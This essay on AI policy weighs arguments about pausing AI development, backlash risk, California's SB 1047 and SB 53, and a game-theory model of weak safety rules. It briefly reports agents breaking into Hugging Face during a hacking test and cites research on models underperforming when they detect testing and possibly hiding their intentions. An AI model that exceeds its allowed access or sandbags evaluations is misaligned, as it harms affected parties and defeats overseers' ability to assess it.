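Supporters of a pause reply that they want an international one. Governments could negotiate a treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have signed, so that none would have to stop alone. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. This would prevent most of the displacement Belrose feared, but only if both governments, which are still in dispute over chips, agreed to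 it. *We're not ready* favors having the whole world pause at once, if that were an option, but expresses less confidence that a partial pause would be good.

### Would AI leap ahead when the pause ended?

Belrose also predicted a sudden jump, because most proposals would halt the training of large models but let companies go on improving chips. She assumed that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years. After a pause of *t* years, the same budget would buy

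2^(t/2.5)

times as much. That is 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times after twenty. After the six months that the open letter asked for, it is only 1.15 times as much. Companies could make the jump bigger by stockpiling chips, but a brief pause would still release far less pent-up capacity than a long one.

She feared a jump because researchers learn how to control powerful models by practising on slightly weaker ones. A government could raise the limit gradually instead, but she doubted any would stick to a schedule. Even if one did, developers would have better chips at each step than they would have had without a pause.

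Her critics can answer that companies would buy fewer chips if they weren't allowed to train bigger models, so progress in hardware would slow as well. Her argument also assumed that a pause would not cover chips, but the 2025 draft treaty covers them. No country has yet halted and then resumed the training of its most advanced models, so nobody knows how big the jump would be.

One of her supporting points has held up well. She argued that existing models would keep improving during a pause, because they give better answers when given more computing power to work through a problem. Since 2024 companies have sold models built to use extra computing power this way, so a ban on training alone would not keep AI at its current level.

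### Would safety research suffer?

Belrose argued that safety research had gone badly before 2020 because researchers had no capable models to study, and that a pause at the level of GPT-4 would hold them back in the same way. The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is in 2026. Researchers now have much more capable models and are far from understanding them, so they would have plenty to study during a pause. They might still miss problems that appear only in the next generation of models.

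She also thought that efforts to make models behave as intended were going well, and found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could behave much better. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* says that researchers had sounded optimistic a few months earlier, but that the hack ended their optimism and made a slowdown look likely. The hack doesn't prove her wrong about GPT-4, which was a much weaker system, but it does weaken the claim that researchers need no extra time. Even so, the post's writer, who had supported a pause, became warier of one after talking to another researcher.

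### Who would decide when to stop?

Belrose's last major prediction was that the question of when to lift a pause would become part of the culture war, with both sides paying little attention to whether AI was safe. She also expected progress in other countries to pressure governments to end the pause quickly.

The American fights over AI rules since then partly support this. Super PACs spent heavily to make the rules an election issue, but the two parties haven't taken opposite sides, and senators from both voted down the proposed ban on state AI laws. Some supporters of a pause now accept that they would need to say beforehand what would end it.

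Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried that a pause might never end. He sorted past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that turned into indefinite bans. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. The table gives his main examples and what became of them.

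| Moratorium | What happened next |
| --- | --- |
| Some experiments that combine DNA from different species, 1974 | Scientists replaced it with safety rules in 1975 |
| US funding for experiments that could make some viruses more dangerous, 2014 | The government lifted it in 2017 and imposed a new one in 2025 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
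| Human cloning and heritable gene editing, various dates | Many countries still ban them |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | A three-month shutdown of older plants led to a full phase-out by 2023 |

Several of these cases fit neither group well. The test moratorium collapsed, and the superpowers had to negotiate a treaty two years later. The virus moratorium ended and then came back. Barnett also picked famous examples, so they can't show how often a temporary halt becomes permanent.

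These cases do suggest what determines whether a pause ends. In 1975 scientists had safety rules ready to replace the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and they were eager to get back to work. There has never been much demand for human cloning, and much of the public finds it wrong. AI companies have enormous sums at stake, which makes an indefinite ban less likely. But Barnett pointed out that nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. A government that insisted on proof could keep extending the pause for decades.

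Barnett also thought a long pause would become steadily harder to enforce. The cost of computing has halved every two to three years, and by one estimate, researchers in image recognition have halved the computing power they need for a given result every nine months. If both trends continued, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $600 in ten years. The pause itself would slow both trends, and progress in image recognition may be a poor guide to other kinds of AI. But a government that began by watching a few large data centres might eventually have to watch ordinary computers, which Barnett feared only a worldwide police state could do.

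This is an extreme form of Hirschman's jeopardy thesis. The usual reply is that treaties seldom fail by becoming too strong, and that countries instead refuse to sign them, or sign and then cheat. People who support limits on AI companies would probably also object if inspectors wanted to see their own laptops. If so, a long pause would be more likely to collapse than to lead to tyranny. Barnett could answer that a single country outside the ban might defeat it, leaving governments to choose between giving up and using force.

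Belrose's jump can happen only if the pause ends suddenly, whereas Barnett's ban requires the pause to continue. Both warnings could still be right, because governments that feared the jump might keep extending the pause until it collapsed. Belrose was careful to separate her own two claims, that a worldwide pause was very unlikely and that the powers needed to enforce one could lead to permanent tyranny.

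Since 2023 governments have mostly moved away from an indefinite ban. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the EU postponed some of its AI rules. Barnett set no deadline for his forecast, so these events can't refute it.

### Pausing early, late or after a disaster

Some people who would support a pause want to save it for the most dangerous moment. They reason that researchers would then have better models to study, and that the public might accept only one pause. If governments stopped AI development this year and nothing bad happened, people might conclude that the danger was imaginary and reject another pause.

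People who predict a backlash against a pause on training new AI models usually compare it to the Covid lockdowns, which lost public support and may have made people less willing to accept restrictions in the next pandemic. But lockdowns disrupted almost everybody's life, whereas a pause would leave existing AI products running. Most of the opposition would probably come from companies and investors, at least at first.

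Supporters of an early pause argue that a government that has paused AI once could do so more easily again, because it would already have inspectors and agreements in place. The return of the virus moratorium in 2025 fits this argument. Supporters also expect opposition to grow as AI becomes more profitable. A company that earns $5 billion a year from its models has much less reason to fight a pause than one that earns $500 billion.

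They also doubt that anyone could stop at exactly the right time. In mid-2026 the US government restricted the release of some new models, which suggests that it can act fast when it is alarmed. But a company that can't release a model can usually keep developing it, so restricting releases is a much weaker measure than pausing development.

Others argue that activists should wait for a disaster to turn the public against AI. In an April Fools' post, *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, Will Petillo argues that accidents such as Chernobyl, rather than campaigners, stopped the growth of nuclear power, and that modest safety work may prevent small AI disasters and so let companies continue towards a fatal one. He concludes that campaigners for a pause should want development to speed up, while accelerationists should want safety rules, to avoid a disaster that would halt AI for decades.

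Petillo answered that people who try to outsmart a complex system often cause harm that they can't undo. He admitted that this argument was weak and promised a fuller one. The plan also needs a disaster that is bad enough to shock the public, clearly due to AI, and small enough to recover from, and nobody can ensure that a disaster will be that size. The response to the disaster might also address the wrong danger. One reader pointed out that the nuclear accidents all involved peaceful uses, and that a complete comparison would have to consider the arms race as well.

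The story about nuclear power, like the one about *Roe*, fits the dates poorly. American orders for new reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in large part because of high costs and slowing demand for electricity. Waiting for a large incident would also be unnecessary if smaller ones can change minds. The Hugging Face hack seems to have done so, and nobody had to hold back safety work for it to happen.

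### Putting the risk into numbers

Here is an invented calculation for a government that has to choose between a strong policy and a weak one. The strong policy is worth 10 points if it lasts. If a backlash reverses it, the government ends up worse off than if it had done nothing, at minus 4. The weak policy is worth 5 if it lasts and minus 4 if not, and it has a 10 per cent chance of reversal. Its expected value is

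0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−4) = 4.1.

If *p* is the chance that a backlash reverses the strong policy, that policy's expected value is

10 × (1 − p) − 4 × p = 10 − 14p.

The strong policy is better than the weak one if 10 − 14*p* is more than 4.1, that is, if *p* is below about 42 per cent. It can be more than four times as likely to fail as the weak policy and still be the better choice. Even if *p* is 60 per cent, the strong policy is worth 1.6, which is better than doing nothing.

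In this example, overestimating the risk of backlash can lead legislators to choose the worse policy. Suppose the true risk is 25 per cent, but legislators who remember only the famous failures put it at 50. They would value the strong policy at 3 points and choose the weak one. Because the strong policy is really worth 6.5, they would lose 2.4 points on average.

Supporters of a weak policy often say that the government can strengthen it later. Suppose the weak policy is worth only 2 of the 5 points as it stands, and the other 3 come from later strengthening. If delay gives the industry time to grow and organise, strengthening becomes less likely, and the government should accept a higher risk of backlash now.

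| Chance of strengthening the weak policy later | Its expected value | The strong policy is better if its risk of reversal is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 4.1 | 42% |
| One in three | 2.3 | 55% |
| None | 1.4 | 61% |

Delay can also help. If the government could build support first and cut the strong policy's risk of reversal from 50 to 20 per cent, that policy's value would rise from 3 to 7.2. But the government might not get another chance to pass it. Assuming that failing to pass the strong policy is worth nothing, the government would do better to adopt the weak policy today if its chance of passing the strong one later were below about 57 per cent.

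The value of minus 4 for a reversed strong policy needs as much justification as the probabilities. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but a year later its supporters had SB 53, which was more than they had started with. If a reversed strong policy still left the government 1 point better off, and the weak policy stayed at 4.1, the strong policy would be better up to a 66 per cent risk of reversal. Belrose expected a failed pause to leave the world much worse off, because AI would leap ahead when the pause ended. If that made failure worth minus 20, the strong policy would be better only up to a risk of about 20 per cent.

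## Which policy designs provoke less opposition, and what do they cost?

A government that fears a backlash can redesign its policy instead of dropping it. In the earlier calculation, the strong policy's expected value was 3 if it had a 50 per cent risk of reversal. Suppose a concession cuts that risk to 25 per cent but makes the policy weaker. If reversal still costs 4 points, the government breaks even when the weaker policy is worth about 5.3 points instead of 10, because

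0.75 × 5.3 − 0.25 × 4 ≈ 3.

Such a concession is therefore worth making only if it gives up less than half of what the policy would achieve. Researchers have properly tested few of these concessions, and much of the evidence comes from climate policy.

### Paying the people who lose

Compensation removes the financial motive for opposing a policy. Evidence from Milan's car owners and Spain's mining towns suggests it can reduce opposition. But money does little to win over people who object to interference itself, as many German homeowners did.

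An AI law could compensate only some of the organisations it burdens. Suppose a licence costs five large firms $400 million each and 50 university laboratories $200,000 each. Paying the laboratories in full would cost $10 million and might deprive the firms of their most sympathetic allies. Paying the firms too would cost another $2 billion and could anger everybody else. Patashnik said on the podcast Trending Globally that backlash is more likely when people think a policy benefits a group that doesn't deserve it.

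Compensation also gives people a reason to exaggerate their losses. Officials would have to decide whether to believe a start-up that says it was about to train a huge model. The offer also has to come early, whereas German homeowners learned their final subsidy terms only after the rush to buy gas boilers.

### Building allies first

In 2015 the political scientist Jonas Meckling and three colleagues argued in *Science* that governments should support clean energy before they make pollution expensive. Subsidies and renewable energy targets give a few companies large benefits and spread the cost thinly. Olson's logic then works in the policy's favour, because those companies have the money and the motive to lobby for stricter rules, such as a carbon price.

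California fits the argument that supporting clean energy first builds support for stricter climate policy later. It began requiring utilities to buy renewable energy in 2002 and passed a broad climate law in 2006. When oil companies funded a ballot measure to suspend that law in 2010, clean energy investors helped pay for the campaign that defeated it. Econofact also notes that places that support alternative energy have been more open to stronger climate policies. But voters who care about the climate may want both, so this doesn't prove that the order matters. Ontario had to freeze its policy even though it paid its wind companies well.

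Sequencing takes money and time, and the new industry will defend its subsidies even after they stop being useful. With AI, the allies might be insurers, universities, or companies that test models. California's SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, lists the University of California, which might host the cluster, as a supporter. The university may have had other reasons to support the bill, and the state still has to find money for the cluster.

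More auditors might have defended SB 53's audit requirement if the state had begun by paying for voluntary audits. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a plan for annual audits of large developers, starting in 2030 so that the young auditing industry could grow. Legislators removed the requirement in September 2025, before there was much of an industry to defend it.

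### Regulating only the largest developers

If a law exempts small developers, fewer people have a reason to fight it. By Olson's logic, the remaining large firms are the best able to organise, but they can no longer campaign alongside start-ups and universities. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's Dario Amodei praised this distinction in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, saying his company didn't want "even just [to] be accused of stifling competition".

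The disadvantage of thresholds based on a company's size is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Newsom (2024) raised a similar objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups repeated it against SB 53, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Experts whom Newsom had asked for advice also cautioned against such thresholds.

The trade groups may have known that covering more companies would create more opponents, but their objection is good. Under SB 53, a developer with $400 million in revenue can train a model as powerful as any of OpenAI's without publishing a safety plan. It must still report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses.

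### Consultation and support from both parties

Consultation can reveal losses that a government has overlooked, and it may reduce distrust of the people writing the rules. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said he would work with researchers including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li had criticised the bill (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). She and two other academics and policy experts led a working group whose report shaped SB 53.

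The report took about nine months, which is a long time in AI. Consultation also tends to favour companies, because they can pay people to attend every meeting. A government can limit this by publishing each draft with the comments it received. Nobody seems to have compared similar technology laws with and without consultation, so it is still unclear whether consultation prevents backlash.

Support from both parties addresses a different cause of backlash, the votes one party can win by attacking the other's law. The contrast between Medicare and the Affordable Care Act suggests that bipartisan support matters, though American politics had also become much more polarised by the time the second law passed. California's Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so at least seven Republicans voted for it.

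The drawback is that each party can demand the removal of whatever it dislikes. A unanimous vote can also mean that a bill requires very little of anyone. Cooperation may not last, as the dispute between the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act shows.

### Waiting for evidence of danger

Opponents of AI rules often say that the danger is speculative. A legislature can answer them by passing strict rules that start only if specified evidence appears. Suppose a strict rule would cost a firm $400 million. The legislature instead requires $10 million of testing now and imposes the strict rule only if a test finds a dangerous capability, which the firm thinks is 20 per cent likely. Its expected cost falls to

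10 + 0.2 × 400 = $90 million.

A lobbying campaign that cuts the law's chances by 5 percentage points is then worth $4.5 million to the firm, down from $20 million. If the campaign costs $10 million, the firm no longer has a financial reason to run it.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a detailed version for models that laboratories use internally. It borrows from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Controls would tighten as soon as a model crossed a threshold announced beforehand on a test of dangerous capabilities. Even without that trigger, safeguards would depend partly on a measure of how much damage a model could do:

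computing power × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, and two models trained with the same computing power can differ widely on both. One that acts with little supervision and connects to many other systems might score 0.9 for autonomy and 0.8 for reach, which multiply to 0.72. The other might score 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.02. The first would score 36 times as high, but both would fall on the same side of a threshold based on computing power alone.

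This would partly answer Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people used a model. But companies could dispute a score for autonomy more easily than a measurement of computing power, which is fairly objective. The scheme is also untried, and Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot.

The main drawback of waiting for evidence is that it may come too late. Mehta cites research in which models underperformed when they detected that they were being tested. A developer might also avoid running a test that could trigger expensive rules, so somebody else would have to run it. Once a result looked likely to trigger the rules, the developer would again have $400 million at stake and a strong reason to lobby.

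### Review and expiry dates

An expiry date reassures people who fear that a bad rule will last for ever. It also changes who has to win the next vote. Opponents of a permanent law need a majority to repeal it, but supporters of an expiring law need one to keep it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. If a law has an 80 per cent chance of renewal every five years, the chance that it survives three renewals is only

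0.8³ ≈ 51%.

A review requirement is safer for a law because the law stays in force if nobody acts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer directly. Now the Legislature has to pass any change, so companies get a new chance to lobby each time. That gives elected politicians more control, but the law could easily fall behind the technology.

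### Patashnik's strategies and the problem of hidden costs

*Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik, 2019) sets out eight strategies for protecting policies that help the general public or the poor. Patashnik wasn't writing about AI, so the AI applications in the right-hand column are invented.

| Strategy | Possible use in an AI law |
| --- | --- |
| Make a programme more redistributive after it is well established | Start with a low licence fee, and later charge the richest firms more |
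| Recognise threats to people's identity and status | Avoid describing people who publish models openly as a menace |
| Rely more on taxes that people hardly notice | Pay for testing with a small levy on computing power |
| Assess the risk of backlash while designing the policy | Estimate who will lose, and poll them, before publishing a bill |
| Balance the party's base against less committed supporters | Drop a duty that campaigners want but moderates won't vote for |
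| Weaken the institutions that support groups seeking special favours | Stop AI firms from funding the body that writes the tests |
| Divide the opposition | Make approval quicker for firms that already test their models |
| Win over opponents in the other party | Include child safety rules that they already support |

Patashnik thinks these strategies can improve a policy's chances but can't completely neutralise its opponents. Some could also protect a bad policy, since dividing opponents, for example, works just as well when they are right.

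The most serious objection to low-visibility taxes is that people can't protest against a cost they haven't noticed, so the lack of protest doesn't mean they agree to pay it. One defence is that organised groups already have too much influence, and a visible tax would make it easy for them to defeat a policy that benefits everybody else. But a government could use the same defence to justify hiding a tax that benefits only its friends.

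Concealment can also make the eventual backlash worse, as it probably did with unlabelled GM soya. It would be fairer to keep the cost to each person small and publish it where anyone can find it. This would provoke some opposition that concealment avoids, but people who later dislike the policy couldn't say that the government deceived them.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's two AI bills show several of these devices in use. The committee's analysis and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* give the main differences:

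| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties apply to | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with specified safeguards | Required, but the developer chooses the safeguards |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
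| Dangerous models | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | No ban, but developers must publish risk summaries |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also does not make developers liable for harm their models cause, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* points out. It mostly requires companies to describe how they handle catastrophic risks and then do what they described. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill turned promises companies had already made into law.

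The fines show how far the bill shrank. If a model's computing power cost $500 million, the maximum fine for a first offence would have been $50 million under SB 1047, but is $1 million under SB 53. The comparison isn't exact, because SB 1047 would have fined developers for causing harm or an imminent risk, while SB 53 fines them for failing to publish, report or follow a plan. Still, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

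Much of this narrowing happened in September 2025, shortly before the final votes. Wiener's bill lost its audit requirement, the maximum fine fell from $10 million, and the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. The special protection for whistleblowers no longer included contractors, and it covers only employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* notes that older law already protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53.

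It isn't clear who asked for these changes. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, his office declined to name the people involved, and the Senate Rules Committee withheld records of direct contacts with him. A supporter of the bill said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team over the whistleblower rules. Private bargaining may have made the bill easier to pass, but voters can't judge whether the companies' reasons were good.

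### Why did Newsom sign the second bill?

The Legislature had passed SB 1047 by a wide margin too, so the main thing to explain is the governor's decision.

Some who had doubts about SB 1047 liked SB 53 better. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, after giving SB 1047 only cautious approval. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic criticised the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" and said that SB 53 would formalise what many companies already did. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53's restraint in *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

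Opposition also shrank. The San Francisco Public Press counts 165 industry-side opponents of SB 1047. The committee lists nine groups against SB 53, four of which would have dropped their opposition if legislators had amended the bill further. The two counts may use different methods, and the committee warned that some groups hadn't had time to update their positions. But the difference is large enough to suggest that narrower duties reduced opposition.

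However, narrowing SB 1047 was not enough to get it signed. Wiener weakened the bill, as the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* shows, but Newsom still vetoed it six weeks later.

His stated reasons for the veto don't explain very well why he signed SB 53 either. The bill kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that he had criticised, and it still applies regardless of whether a model is used in a risky setting. Its annual review meets only part of his demand for flexibility.

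The political setting had changed as well. SB 53 drew on a report that Newsom had commissioned, so a second veto would have been harder to justify. The US Senate had voted in July to leave states free to regulate AI, and Congress had passed no safety law. Newsom had written in his veto message that a California-only law might be justified in those circumstances.

Both explanations are probably right, since Newsom needed a bill he could call different from SB 1047 and the report gave him a reason to support one. Nobody can tell whether the September concessions were necessary, because the stronger version, which had passed the Assembly committee 10 to 0, never reached his desk.

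New York's RAISE Act suggests that California may have conceded too much in SB 53. OpenAI and Leading the Future lobbied New York's governor to copy SB 53, and she proposed replacing nearly all of the RAISE Act with the California law's text. The bill's sponsors resisted and kept some stronger provisions, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and the governor still signed it. A similar stand might have failed in California, which has more large AI developers to upset. The episode also shows how companies can use a weak law in one state to argue for weakening a bill in another.

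SB 53's supporters can reply that a weak law may become stronger in practice. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* suggests that courts could use published safety plans to decide what counts as reasonable care. It also warns that, without audits, finding out whether a company follows its plan depends heavily on insiders. A company's lawyers also have a reason to promise less, because the company can be fined for breaking its plan but not for writing an undemanding one.

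### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A law with weak duties might seem harmless at worst. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that it can leave a product less safe than no law would, even if everyone obeys. Their model has a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, such as a firm that turns a chatbot into a tool for doctors. Events happen in this order:

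1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can make it safer.
5. The companies sell the product and divide the revenue.

Either company can pull out when its turn comes, and then neither earns anything.

In the simplest example, the revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer gets a share δ of the revenue and supplies safety β₀, and the specialist raises the total to β₁, their profits are

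developer: δβ₁ − β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

Without a rule, the companies split the revenue equally and each adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, for a total of 0.50. Adding more would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the companies would have reached anyway, and requires nothing of the developer. If the split stays equal, the developer can stop spending on safety, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist then spends 0.2401 to earn 0.245, which is barely better than pulling out.

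In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies also renegotiate the revenue split to maximise their joint profit. The developer then takes 87.75 per cent and has to add some safety itself, because otherwise the specialist would pull out.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49, equal split | Minimum of 0.49, new split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety the developer adds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Safety the specialist adds | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.245 |
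| **Final safety** | **0.50** | **0.49** | **0.49** |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.370 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.005 | 0 |

The product is only 2 per cent less safe, but a weaker rule can reduce safety more. If the split stays equal, the same formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, so a minimum just above 0.375 would make the product about a quarter less safe. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by cutting its spending, so safety stays at 0.50.

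A strong rule for both companies does much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the total to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have wanted this deal even without a law, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

The result assumes that customers will pay more for safer products. If they wouldn't, neither company would spend anything on safety without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't make matters worse. The specialist must also be able to make up for the safety work that the developer skips, which may be unrealistic for an AI model with dangerous knowledge built into it. The developer must be confident that the specialist will obey the law, and must face little or no minimum safety requirement of its own, since the harm comes from a weak rule aimed mainly at the specialist. Laufer and colleagues found the same effect in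 simulations where companies also chose how well the product performed, but they didn't test for it in real companies.

The model gives no reason to expect SB 53 to backfire, because that law puts its duties on developers and sets no minimum level of safety. The model is more relevant to a concession that companies often request, which is to regulate how AI is used instead of regulating AI models themselves. Opponents of SB 1047 argued for this, and the trade groups that objected to SB 53 wanted a developer's duties to end once an unrelated company had substantially modified its AI model. A legislator who agrees to such a request could prevent the law from backfiring by keeping a real duty on developers. The alternative is to require more safety from specialists than the market would have produced, an amount that regulators can't easily determine.
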